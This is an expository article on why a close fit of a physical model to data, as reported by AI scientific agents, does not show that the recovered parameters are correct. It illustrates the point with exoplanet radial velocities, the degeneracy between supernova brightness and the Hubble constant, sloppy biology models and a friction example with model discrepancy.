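# Goodness of fit and the recovery of physical parameters in the evaluation of AI scientific agents

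## What a fit score measures and what a scientist wants to know

A model is an equation with some unknown numbers, and fitting it to data means adjusting those numbers until its output is as close as possible to a set of measurements. Some of the numbers, such as the zero point of an instrument, are needed only for the fit. Others, called physical parameters, represent properties of the real system, such as the mass of a planet or the conductivity of a metal. Physical parameters are usually the reason for doing the fit. For example, an astronomer fits a curve to a star's velocities to learn how long a planet takes to orbit it.

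AI systems now fit physical models to data too. A scientific agent is a language model that runs code, simulators or experiments over many steps to answer a scientific question. Its report often ends with a list of physical parameters and a statement that the fitted model matches the data to within the measurement noise. Even then, the parameters may not be the true values. Anyone can compute the match without knowing the true values, which makes it convenient but also limits what we can conclude from it.

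### Why agents get fit scores

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is an agent that depends heavily on a score. A language model repeatedly rewrites a piece of scientific software, a program grades each version, and a tree search uses the grades to pick which versions to develop further. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) applies ERA only to "scorable tasks", where a program can compute the quality of an answer. On one such task, combining gene-activity data from different laboratories, ERA produced 40 methods that beat the best human-made ones on a public leaderboard. A change critical to the top method came at attempt 429, which is more drafts than a panel of experts would realistically grade.

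The agents in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) ran psychological studies with human participants, on topics such as visual memory and mental imagery, and wrote up the results in three manuscripts. Human scientists who read them found competent statistics but occasional faults in theoretical distinctions, statistical reporting and interpretation. This kind of judgement addresses what a reader wants to know, but it is slow.

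Goodness of fit (how closely the model's predictions match the data, usually relative to the noise) is about the easiest automatic score to compute. It takes a few lines of code and needs only the data and the submitted parameters, so it works even on real data for which nobody knows the answer. An agent can also compute its own fit score as it works and use it to decide when to stop. Grading the parameters themselves requires knowing their true values, which in practice means using simulated data or a system that people have already worked out.

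### A star's wobble

Planet-hunting offers a clean case of the problem. A planet does not circle a fixed star: both bodies move around their common centre of mass. The star therefore swings toward and away from the observer once per orbit, and the Doppler effect shifts the lines in its spectrum back and forth. The radial velocity is the star's speed along the line of sight. Hara and Ford (2023), in *Statistical methods for exoplanet detection with radial velocities*, write the signal of a single planet as

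$$v(t) = K\left[\cos(\omega + \nu(t)) + e\cos\omega\right].$$

The semi-amplitude $K$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest velocity. The eccentricity $e$ is 0 for a circular orbit and approaches 1 for a very elongated one. The angle $\omega$ gives the orientation of the ellipse. The angle $\nu(t)$ gives the star's position on the ellipse at time $t$ and depends on the orbital period $P$, $e$ and a starting phase. So each planet has five adjustable parameters. A circular orbit gives a sine wave, but from about $e = 0.3$ the curve is visibly lopsided, typically with a sharp rise and a slow fall or the reverse.

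The planet's mass $m$ comes out of the semi-amplitude:

$$K = \left(\frac{2\pi G}{P}\right)^{1/3}\frac{m\sin i}{(m+M)^{2/3}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-e^2}},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the star's mass and $i$ is the tilt of the orbit, which the velocities alone usually leave unknown. The signals are small. The Earth moves the Sun by 9 centimetres per second, and the newest spectrographs have reached a precision of three to four and a half times that on a few nights.

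Most Sun-like stars have several planets, and to a good approximation their signals add together. An observer measures only the sum, at between 20 and 1,000 irregularly spaced times, and has to work out how many planets there are and the five numbers for each.

An error in one parameter carries over into the quantities calculated from it. Suppose an agent reports half the true period but gets $K$ and $e$ right. The formula above then gives a planet mass about 21% too low. Kepler's third law also places the planet too close to its star, so it appears to receive two and a half times as much starlight as it does, which would mislead anyone assessing whether it could hold liquid water.

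### The scores themselves

All the usual scores start from the residual, the difference between a measured value $y_i$ and the value $\hat y_i$ that the fitted model gives:

$$r_i = y_i - \hat y_i.$$

The root-mean-square (RMS) residual is the typical size of a miss, in the units of the data:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2}.$$

To judge it one needs the noise floor, the residual size to expect from measurement noise alone. How close to the floor is close enough is a matter of choice. In the planet-finding tasks that Liu, Zhang and colleagues set for agents in *STARGAZER* (2026), the limit is 1.5 times the median measurement uncertainty. That sounds strict, but a missed planet on a circular orbit adds only about $K^2/2$ to the mean squared residual. With noise of 1 metre per second, an agent could overlook a planet with a semi-amplitude of 1.5 metres per second entirely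 and still come in at about 1.46. (The benchmark has other criteria to catch this.)

Chi-squared measures each miss against the uncertainty $\sigma_i$ of that particular measurement:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2, \qquad \chi^2_{\rm red} = \frac{\chi^2}{d}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of degrees of freedom, which most people take to be the number of measurements minus the number of adjustable parameters. The quotient, reduced chi-squared, should be near 1 if the residuals are about as large as the noise. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) derives that rule from the mean of the chi-squared distribution and warns against relying on any single-number summary of a complex dataset.

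A good fit need not have a reduced chi-squared very close to 1. Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010), in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, point out that even the true model with the true parameter values gives 1 only on average, with a scatter of about $\sqrt{2/N}$ for $N$ measurements. The range within three standard deviations is 0.865 to 1.135 for 1,000 measurements and roughly 0.5 to 1.5 for 75.

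Their other, more basic objection is that nobody has a reliable way to count the degrees of freedom when the parameters enter the equation nonlinearly, as an orbital period does. Their example is the three-parameter curve $A\cos(Bx + C)$. With no limit on the frequency $B$, it can fit any set of irregularly timed measurements arbitrarily closely, because it can oscillate as fast as needed between them. The usual count gives it $N-3$ degrees of freedom, but it has none. The velocity signal of a planet on a circular orbit has exactly this form, and only physical limits on the period restrict how fast the curve can oscillate.

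The likelihood is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the observed measurements if the fitted model and its parameter values were exactly right. For independent Gaussian noise,

$$\mathcal L = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_i^2}}\,e^{-r_i^2/2\sigma_i^2}, \qquad -2\ln\mathcal L = \chi^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(2\pi\sigma_i^2).$$

When the uncertainties are known, the same parameters maximize the likelihood and minimize chi-squared. The likelihood is the probability of the data given the parameters, which is easily confused with the probability that the parameters are right given the data. Calculating the latter also requires a judgement of how plausible each value was beforehand. Finding the highest likelihood is itself difficult. Hara and Ford note that realistic velocity datasets often have millions of local maxima, any of which can trap a search that starts nearby.

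The uncertainties may not be known either. Astronomers commonly add an extra noise term, "jitter", to cover whatever the instrument's error bars leave out, including planets missing from the model. This is sensible, but if the fit itself sets the size of the jitter, the jitter grows to cover the model's errors, and chi-squared per measurement settles near 1 even for a poor model. Saying that a model matches the data "to within the noise" therefore means rather little unless we know how large the fitted jitter is.

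Last comes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln\mathcal L_{\max} + k\ln N.$$

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each of the $k$ parameters to a measure of how poorly the best fit matches the data, and lower is better. With 75 measurements, five more parameters add $5\ln 75 \approx 21.6$, so with fixed uncertainties an extra planet lowers the BIC only if it reduces chi-squared by more than that. This improves on looking at residuals alone, because adding parameters to a model never makes the residuals at the best fit larger. But the BIC only ranks the models someone thought to compare. Liddle (2007), in *Information criteria for astrophysical model selection*, observes that as data accumulate, the BIC gives full support to the best model in the set, even if that model is not true.

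### Four claims that a score may be asked to support

Imagine an agent with 75 velocities of a star, each good to about 1 metre per second. It reports one planet with a period of 40 days, give or take 0.1, and an RMS residual of 1 metre per second. A reader could take this as support for any of four claims:

1. The fitted model matches these 75 measurements.
2. It will predict the velocities that a telescope measures next year.
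3. Its parameters are true: there is one planet, and its year lasts 40 days.
4. Its stated uncertainty is honest: intervals made in this way contain the true value as often as they should.

Of the items in the list, the RMS directly measures only the match, and even there a single number can mislead. Andrae and colleagues re-examined an analysis by Vogt and colleagues (2010), who had concluded that six planets orbit the star GJ 581 where others had found four. Reduced chi-squared fell steadily as planets were added, from 8.4 with one to 3.5 with four and 2.5 with six. Andrae and colleagues then tested whether the residuals, each divided by its uncertainty, had the bell-shaped distribution that pure noise would give them. Agreement was best at four planets, with a probability of about 1 in 8,000, and far worse at six, at about 1 in 14 million. Adding the last two planets therefore made the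 residuals smaller but less like noise. Neither model was compatible with the truth on this test, and the most likely cause was the assumption that the orbits were circular.

Testing a model's predictions on data held out from the fit can reveal that the model is so flexible it has fitted the noise, which the fitting error cannot reveal. For some purposes, accurate prediction is enough. ERA also wrote models to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. A health department planning beds for next week can use a good forecast whatever the model's parameters mean, but the forecast's accuracy doesn't show that those parameters are physically correct. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that explaining and predicting are different aims of statistical modelling and that people often confuse them.

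The astronomer asked whether the parameters are true, but none of the formulas above contains the true parameter values. They contain the measurements, the model's output, the assumed noise and, in the BIC, a count of parameters. Parameter recovery, the agreement between reported and true values, is a separate quantity. To conclude from a small residual that the period is correct, one also needs at least a reason to think that no quite different set of values would have fitted as well.

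The stated uncertainty has the same difficulty, because it is also calculated from the fit. A common method is to move a parameter away from its best-fit value until chi-squared has risen by 1, and report that distance as the error. The result is only as reliable as the model and noise estimate used. *Error estimation in astronomy* (2010) cites rescaling the error bars until reduced chi-squared equals exactly 1 as an example of bad practice, which assumes the model is right. The proper test is coverage, the share of reported intervals that contain the true value.

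Some scores do evaluate uncertainty, such as the one used for the COVID-19 forecasts, which rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated intervals. In a retrospective test, ERA averaged 26 on this score and the official combined forecast averaged 29, where lower is better. Forecasts can be scored this way because next week's admissions are eventually reported and anyone can check them against the interval, whereas no later report gives a planet's true period.

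### Earlier warnings

Researchers in statistics and related fields made most of these points well before anyone built a scientific agent. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, call it a mistake to trust a theory with free parameters because it fits closely. A reader also needs to know three things that a good fit does not show: how wide a range of outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether they were ever likely to occur.

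Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, separated two goals of data analysis, prediction and information about how nature works, and complained that his colleagues drew the information from models they had barely checked. Conclusions from a fitted model, he wrote, are about "the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." Standard goodness-of-fit tests were also weak checks. When he simulated a seven-variable problem with a controlled amount of curvature, they did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Two competent statisticians could therefore fit models that both pass the tests but describe the same process differently. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, likewise writes that when many models are equally good, the analyst cannot tell which one generated the data.

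In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan added a term to the fitted model for model discrepancy, the gap that remains between the model and the real process even at the best parameter values. According to the lecture slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), one purpose was to keep the fit from distorting the physical parameters to compensate for that gap.

Liu and colleagues found that their AI agents often fitted the velocities well but got the planets wrong. They raise this with developers as a question of construct validity, that is, whether the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. They want training to include direct tests of the science as well as reducing residuals. The request has some force because an agent, unlike most human analysts, may have been trained on the same score that readers later take as evidence.

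## How a good fit can come with wrong parameters: the statistical theory

A fitted model can match its data closely and still have wrong parameter values, for two reasons. Sometimes the model is correct, but other parameter values fit equally well, or so nearly as well that noise hides the difference. This is called a degeneracy. In other cases, the model leaves out some physics, which is called a model discrepancy. The values that minimize the residuals then differ from the true ones, because changing a parameter partly makes up for the missing physics. More data of the same kind can resolve a near-degeneracy but not an exact one. Under a model discrepancy, more data mostly shrink the error bar around the wrong value.

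### Structural and practical identifiability

Suppose a model predicts $\hat y = abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are physical parameters. With $a=2$ and $b=3$ it gives the same line as with $a=1$ and $b=6$, so measurements of $y$ can only ever reveal the product. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine it. Writing $\theta$ for the whole list of parameters, the condition for all of them is

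$$\hat y(x;\theta) = \hat y(x;\theta') \ \text{ for every } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \theta'.$$

Whether a parameter is identifiable depends on what the experiment measures as well as on the equation. In the model $\hat y = abx$, for example, measuring $a$ separately makes $b$ identifiable. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) therefore warns against applying a textbook example's identifiability result to an experiment with different measurements. It also warns against mistaking a lack of identifiability for a software problem. Without the separate measurement of $a$, an optimizer returns different values of $a$ and $b$ from different starting points. This looks like a failure to converge, but a better optimizer will not fix it.

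A parameter is practically identifiable if the available data narrow down its value, given the number of measurements, the points at which they were taken, and their noise. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) describes practical identifiability as a property of the model and the dataset together. It is a stricter condition than structural identifiability, because noisy data cannot determine a parameter that perfect data would leave undetermined.

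Practical identifiability has no universally accepted rigorous definition, as *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes. A common working definition, set out in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026), uses the likelihood. The analyst fixes the parameter at a trial value, refits all the others, and measures how much worse the best achievable fit becomes. With known Gaussian noise, the trial values for which chi-squared rises by less than 3.84 form an approximate 95% interval. The parameter is practically identifiable if that interval is narrow enough for the purpose.

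### The Hubble constant and the brightness of supernovae

Cosmology has an exact degeneracy of the $ab$ kind. Supernovae of type Ia are exploding stars that all reach nearly the same peak brightness, so astronomers can work out how far away one is from how bright it looks. They express brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which larger numbers mean fainter objects. For a supernova at redshift $z$ (a measure of how much cosmic expansion has stretched its light), the predicted magnitude is

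$$m(z) = M_{\rm SN} - 5\log_{10}H_0 + 5\log_{10}D(z) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $M_{\rm SN}$ is the intrinsic brightness of the supernova on the magnitude scale. $H_0$ is the Hubble constant, the present rate of cosmic expansion, in kilometres per second per megaparsec. The function $D(z)$ depends on how the expansion rate has changed over time, but not on $H_0$.

Raising $H_0$ from 70 to 73 puts every supernova closer and lowers every predicted magnitude by $5\log_{10}(73/70) = 0.091$. If supernovae also give off 8% less light than previously thought, $M_{\rm SN}$ rises by 0.091 and every prediction returns exactly to its original value. Observing more supernovae, or measuring their magnitudes perfectly, would not help distinguish the two cases.

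*Supernovae as cosmological probes* (2015) describes the usual practice of setting the Hubble constant to a reasonable value, such as 70, and fitting the brightness. The 70 reported by such an analysis is an input, but a reader who saw only a table of parameters and an excellent chi-squared could easily mistake it for a measurement. The fit can still constrain $D(z)$, because changing $D(z)$ changes the shape of the curve. A good fit may therefore determine some parameters well and leave others entirely undetermined.

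To measure $H_0$, astronomers need separate information about $M_{\rm SN}$. *Constraints on Bianchi-I type universe with SH0ES anchored Pantheon+ SNIa data* (2023) gets it from galaxies that contain both a supernova and Cepheids, pulsating stars whose distances astronomers can measure independently. The paper mainly studies a universe that expands at different rates in different directions. In that model, $M_{\rm SN}$ and the average $H_0$ no longer combine into a single constant, so supernovae alone could in principle separate them if the directional effect were strong enough. Whether a parameter is identifiable can therefore depend on the model's other assumptions, such as whether the universe expands equally in all directions.

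### Flat directions and the Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix shows which combinations of parameters the data determine and how well. For independent Gaussian noise its entries are

$$I_{jk} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\,\frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

Each derivative is the amount by which one predicted value moves when one parameter changes slightly. Near the best fit, a change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters raises chi-squared by about

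$$\Delta\chi^2 \approx \sum_{j,k} I_{jk}\,\Delta\theta_j\,\Delta\theta_k.$$

Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction in parameter space, a particular mixture of the parameters. Moving a distance $s$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises chi-squared by $\lambda s^2$, so chi-squared rises by 1 at a distance of $1/\sqrt\lambda$. The data therefore constrain a mixture tightly when its eigenvalue is large. When the eigenvalue is zero, the likelihood is flat in that direction, so the parameters can change along it without making the fit worse.

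The supernova case is small enough to write out. Let the two parameters be $M_{\rm SN}$ and $h = 5\log_{10}H_0$, and hold the rest of the cosmology fixed. Every predicted magnitude has derivative $1$ with respect to $M_{\rm SN}$ and $-1$ with respect to $h$. With $N$ supernovae, each good to $\sigma$,

$$I = \frac{N}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $2N/\sigma^2$, for the difference between the two parameters, and 0, for raising both equally. Adding supernovae increases the first eigenvalue but leaves the second at 0. Error bars normally come from inverting this matrix, which is impossible here. In practice, rounding errors may let the software invert it anyway and return an absurdly large uncertainty, which at least serves as a warning.

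A Cepheid calibration that fixes $M_{\rm SN}$ to within $s$ adds $1/s^2$ to the top left entry of the matrix. The matrix then has an inverse, and the variance of $h$ is $s^2 + \sigma^2/N$. Observing additional distant supernovae reduces only the second term, so the calibration limits how precisely the Hubble constant can be known. If the calibration is good to 0.03 magnitudes, the limit is about 1.4%, or 1 km/s/Mpc for a Hubble constant of 73 km/s/Mpc.

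The Fisher matrix contains only derivatives at the best fit, so it describes only the immediate surroundings of that point. Very different parameter values may fit the data equally well without affecting the matrix. Hara and Ford's millions of local maxima in planet searches illustrate how often there are other candidate solutions far from the best fit.

### Sloppy models

Models with many parameters often have many nearly flat directions, even when none is perfectly flat. In 2007 Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes in living cells, such as daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling. Each model had between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. They treated the published parameter values as true and computed how much the simulated amount of every molecule changed when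 the parameters changed. They then found the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which is the Fisher matrix for an ideal fit.

In all but one of the models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. Since uncertainty is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, the least constrained combination of parameters would be over a thousand times as uncertain as the best constrained. The eigenvalues in between were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there was no clear cutoff between the combinations that matter and the rest. Models with this pattern are called "sloppy". Most of the eigenvectors also mixed many parameters, so the uncertainty affects individual parameters and not just combinations of them.

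Gutenkunst and colleagues then estimated how precisely parameters could be recovered if the model were exactly right and there were a hundred data points per parameter, each measured to within 10%. Even then, for most of the models, many parameters had 95% intervals whose upper end was more than double the lower end. These widths are estimates because they come from the quadratic approximation above. Sloppiness differs from a lack of structural identifiability, because every interval would shrink with enough data. But shrinking an interval tenfold takes a hundred times as much data of the same kind, and narrowing the loosest direction to the present width of the tightest would take a million times as much.

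These models can still predict well. An earlier model of how cells respond to growth factors had 48 parameters and was fitted to only 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, the 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Even so, the model predicted the effects of new interventions precisely enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of those predictions. This was possible because moving along a loose direction barely changes the model's behaviour, and the predictions depended mainly on the tight directions.

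Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that modellers should concentrate on predictions, and they argue that even direct measurements of the parameters would have to be very precise and complete to do better. They make an exception for people directly interested in the rate constants, which covers anyone who asks a scientific agent for the value of a physical parameter. In the growth-factor model, accurate prediction, the second of the four claims about the agent's planet, was possible with almost no knowledge of the individual parameters.

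### One eccentric planet or two circular ones

Planet-hunting has a near-degeneracy in which even the number of objects is uncertain. The previous section gave the velocity signal of one planet as $K[\cos(\omega+\nu)+e\cos\omega]$. The angle $\nu$ advances unevenly, because a planet on an eccentric orbit moves faster when it is close to its star. Let $\phi$ be the orbital phase, an angle that starts at the planet's closest approach and advances steadily by one full turn per orbit. For small eccentricity,

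$$\nu \approx \phi + 2e\sin\phi.$$

Putting this into the cosine and dropping terms in $e^2$ gives

$$\cos(\omega+\nu) \approx \cos(\phi+\omega) - 2e\sin\phi\,\sin(\phi+\omega).$$

The product of sines can be rewritten with the identity $2\sin\phi\sin(\phi+\omega) = \cos\omega - \cos(2\phi+\omega)$. The term $e\cos\omega$ then cancels, leaving

$$v \approx K\left[\cos(\phi+\omega) + e\cos(2\phi+\omega)\right].$$

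The second term is a sine wave with half the period and amplitude $Ke$. A second planet on a circular orbit with half the first planet's period would add a wave of the same form. So one planet on a slightly eccentric orbit and two planets on circular orbits with a 2:1 period ratio give the same velocities to first order in $e$. The match holds for any orientation of the eccentric orbit, since $\omega$ only sets the starting phase of the supposed inner planet.

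The first real difference between the two models is a wave with a third of the planet's period and an amplitude of $\tfrac98 Ke^2$. If the planet has $K = 50$ metres per second and $e = 0.05$, the false companion has a semi-amplitude of 2.5 metres per second. For a Sun-like star and a planet with a 40-day period, the companion would appear to have at least 11 times the Earth's mass. The third wave has an amplitude of only about 0.14 metres per second. With 75 measurements, each with an uncertainty of 1 metre per second, it changes chi-squared by an expected 0.7, which is far too little to notice.

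A penalty for extra parameters cannot settle the matter either. Two circular orbits with periods locked at 2:1 have as many free parameters as one eccentric orbit, so the BIC penalty is the same for both.

The problem can also be described as a direction in parameter space along which the fit barely changes. In a model with an outer planet that may be eccentric and an inner planet on a circular orbit at half the period, any outer eccentricity $e$ between 0 and 0.05 fits about equally well, provided the inner planet's semi-amplitude is $2.5 - 50e$. A one-planet model omits this tradeoff, and fitting it gives $e = 0.050$ with a standard error of about 0.003, which looks like overwhelming evidence against a circular orbit. That standard error is correct if there is only one planet, but the data have not established that.

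Anglada-Escudé, López-Morales and Chambers (2008), in *How eccentric orbital solutions can hide planetary systems in 2:1 resonant orbits*, tested how often two planets in a 2:1 resonance could be mistaken for one planet on an eccentric orbit in real data. They refitted 163 sets of published velocities with a single circular orbit, a pair of circular orbits at 2:1 and an eccentric orbit. To test whether a difference in fit was significant, they simulated noisy data from the worse-fitting of the eccentric and 2:1 solutions and counted how often the other fit better by chance. About 35% of the published eccentric one-planet solutions were statistically indistinguishable from a 2:1 pair, and another 40% were indistinguishable from a single circular orbit. In 63% of the cases that were clearly not a single circular orbit, they could not tell the eccentric orbit from the 2:1 pair.

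Astronomers chose one eccentric planet over a pair by custom, because they try the single planet first and have no reason to look further if it fits. That doesn't mean a third of the eccentric planets are really pairs. Later observations revealed a pair in one system and confirmed an eccentric orbit in another. Astronomers first reported a single planet with an eccentricity of about 0.31 around the star GJ 876, but more data revealed two planets with orbital periods in a 2:1 ratio. For GJ 436, observations with the Spitzer telescope showed the planet passing behind its star at the time predicted for an eccentric orbit, three hours from the time predicted for a circular one.

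Anglada-Escudé and colleagues also state that velocities alone can settle the question only if $Ke^2\sqrt N$ divided by the RMS residual exceeds 4.32. This ratio is 1.08 in the example above, and reaching 4.32 would take about 1,200 measurements. Even that many may not be enough, because activity on the star's surface adds noise that a better spectrograph cannot remove. A single observation of a different kind, like the one from Spitzer, can be more informative than a thousand extra velocities.

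### A machine with friction

So far the true model has always been among the candidates. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied what happens when it is not, with an example simple enough to work out by hand. A machine turns effort $x$ into work $y$. In theory $y = \theta x$, where $\theta$ is the machine's efficiency. Real machines have friction, which matters more at higher effort, and the true relation is

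$$y = \frac{\theta x}{1 + x/20}, \qquad \theta = 0.65.$$

An analyst who does not know about the friction fits the straight line $\theta x$. The least-squares slope is $\sum x_i y_i/\sum x_i^2$. With many measurements spread evenly between $x = 0.2$ and $x = 4$, it settles at

$$\theta^* = 0.65\,\frac{\int_{0.2}^{4} x^2/(1+x/20)\,dx}{\int_{0.2}^{4} x^2\,dx} \approx 0.566,$$

a value that Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, also derive. The true efficiency is 0.65, so the estimate is 13% too low. With 31 measurements and noise of 0.01, the standard error is about 0.00075, which puts the truth more than 110 standard errors away. With 3,100 measurements it would be about 1,100 standard errors away, because the interval shrinks and its centre stays put.

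The true value fits much worse than the wrong one. A line with slope 0.65 has an RMS error of 0.205 against the noise-free curve, compared with 0.046 for the line with slope 0.566. If an agent started at the correct efficiency and reduced the residuals, its score would improve at every step as its estimate moved away from the correct efficiency.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015), a set of lecture slides on the same example, gives estimates for different amounts of data over different ranges of effort, with much noisier measurements. The true value is always 0.65, and the figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

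| Number of measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

Down the middle column, the true value is 3.0, 4.7 and then 6.6 standard errors from the estimate. The 0.656 in the first column is due to chance and disappears with more data.

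The range of the measurements matters more than their number. Friction hardly affects the machine at low effort, so measurements there are closer to what the straight line assumes. If the analyst used only efforts between 0.2 and 1, the slope would settle at about 0.626, which would remove roughly 70% of the error. However, a shorter range makes the slope estimate less precise. With noise of 0.01 and 31 measurements, the standard error rises to only 0.003, so the shorter range is clearly better. With noise of 0.25, the standard error would be 0.07, and random error would hide the gain.

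Fitting over a short range does not always solve the problem, however. O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and cools again as the medium cools. The model has an initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, and a cooling parameter, whose true value is 0.413. Fitting 91 measurements from early times gives estimates of 10.57 and 0.159. Fitting measurements over a period four times as long gives 12.77 and 0.401. The shorter period gives a better estimate of the heating rate and the longer period a better estimate of the cooling parameter, but no range that O'Hagan tried gets both right.

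The example also shows that it can be unclear what the "true" value of a parameter means when the model is wrong. The machine's efficiency can be defined without the straight-line model, as the slope of the real curve at zero effort. The cooling parameter is harder to define, because the model assumes exponential cooling and the real object does not cool that way. O'Hagan has to choose a definition, based on the rate of cooling at one point of the real curve. Evaluators have to define what a parameter refers to in the real system before they can judge whether an agent has recovered it, and the fitted model may not provide that definition.

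Errors from missing physics can be large even in ordinary experiments. Li and Xiong simulate a ball falling for one second from a height of eight metres, with air resistance that the fitted model leaves out. Drag slows the ball, and the model can account for the slower fall only through weaker gravity. The best fit gives a gravitational acceleration of 7.41 metres per second squared, while the true value in the simulation is 10.

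### How model error turns into parameter error

The same thing happens in any model, and the Fisher matrix shows how much. Let $\delta_i$ be the discrepancy at measurement $i$, that is, the real value minus the model's value with the true parameters. If it is small enough for a linear approximation, the fit moves the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta \approx I^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial\theta}.$$

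The sum measures how closely the discrepancy resembles the effect of changing each parameter. The fitted parameters absorb whatever part of the discrepancy a change in them can reproduce, and only the rest stays in the residuals. For the machine, the resulting shift is $\sum x_i\delta_i/\sum x_i^2$, or about $-0.084$, which is the error found above. Doubling the number of measurements doubles both the sum and $I$, so the shift stays the same while the standard error falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

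The formula also connects discrepancy with sloppiness. A discrepancy of a given size can shift the parameters along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. If one eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another, the largest possible shift along its eigenvector is a thousand times larger. So the parameters that the data determine poorly are also the ones that small errors in the model can shift furthest. Published values of such parameters are therefore suspect even if the model is nearly right.

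### Adding a term for the discrepancy

An obvious response is to put the missing part into the equation. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed what is now the standard version:

$$y_i = f(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $f$ is the physical model, $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise and $\delta(x)$ is an unknown smooth curve. They described $\delta$ by a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to curves before the data are seen. In the simplest version, curves close to zero are the most probable. The analysis then estimates $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

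This creates an exact degeneracy. For any value of $\theta$, setting $\delta(x) = \text{reality} - f(x,\theta)$ reproduces reality perfectly. An efficiency of 0.65 with one discrepancy curve and an efficiency of 0.5 with another give identical predictions for the machine, so no amount of data can separate them, and the choice between them depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. A prior that favours small discrepancies favours efficiencies near the biased value, because that value needs a discrepancy of only 0.046, while the true efficiency needs 0.205.

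The results support this. Li and Xiong quote estimates for the machine that average 0.535 from 31 measurements and 0.533 from 61, slightly further from the truth than the straight-line estimates. The method's one advantage here is that its interval is much wider and does not narrow around the wrong value as more data are added. But in O'Hagan's account of the example, the interval still misses the true value.

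The discrepancy term works well for prediction. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) finds in a theoretical analysis that the method's predictions converge on the real response, even though its parameter estimates can be unreasonable. The predictions converge only where there are data. O'Hagan shows that more measurements between 0 and 4 improve predictions for the machine at $x = 1.5$ but not at $x = 6$. The method would therefore be of little use to someone who wanted the efficiency in order to predict the machine's behaviour at higher effort.

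To recover the efficiency, the analyst has to know something about the discrepancy in advance. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan required it to be zero at zero effort, to have zero slope there, and to be decreasing at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$. Under these conditions, they estimated the efficiency at 0.641 and 0.638. The conditions are sensible for friction, but they are strong. Requiring zero slope at zero effort in effect specifies that the efficiency is the slope of the real curve at that point, which is most of the information needed to estimate it.

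To assume less, Li and Xiong split the discrepancy into a part due to missing physics and a part due to wrong parameter values, then fix the average of the first part over some range. Assuming that the straight line is right on average over the full range gives an estimate of 0.574, hardly better than ignoring friction. Assuming that it is right on average up to $x = 1$ gives 0.629. One choice of average gives exactly 0.650, but finding it requires knowing the true curve.

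Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, a teaching text for nuclear physicists, takes a similar approach. It builds the discrepancy term from qualitative statements such as "the theory is more reliable in this regime than in that one", on the grounds that physicists can often supply these when they cannot supply numbers. In each of these methods, the improvement comes from someone's knowledge of where the model fails. An agent could get such knowledge from its training or a textbook, but not from the fit.

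### What shows in the residuals

Parameter values in an exact degeneracy give identical predictions, so the residuals are identical at every measurement. Every score is therefore the same, as is the result of any test of whether the residuals look like noise. Checking the predictions against new data of the same kind would not distinguish them either. For example, a Hubble constant of 70 and one of 73 predict next year's supernovae equally well. In a near-degeneracy such as the eccentric planet, the predictions differ, but the difference is too small to detect above the noise until there are enough measurements.

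Missing physics often shows up in the residuals. In the friction example with noise of 0.01, the RMS residual is about 0.047, nearly five times the noise floor. The measurements lie above the fitted line up to an effort of about 3 and below it from there on. Anyone who plotted the residuals would see that something was wrong, but not that the fitted efficiency was 13% too low.

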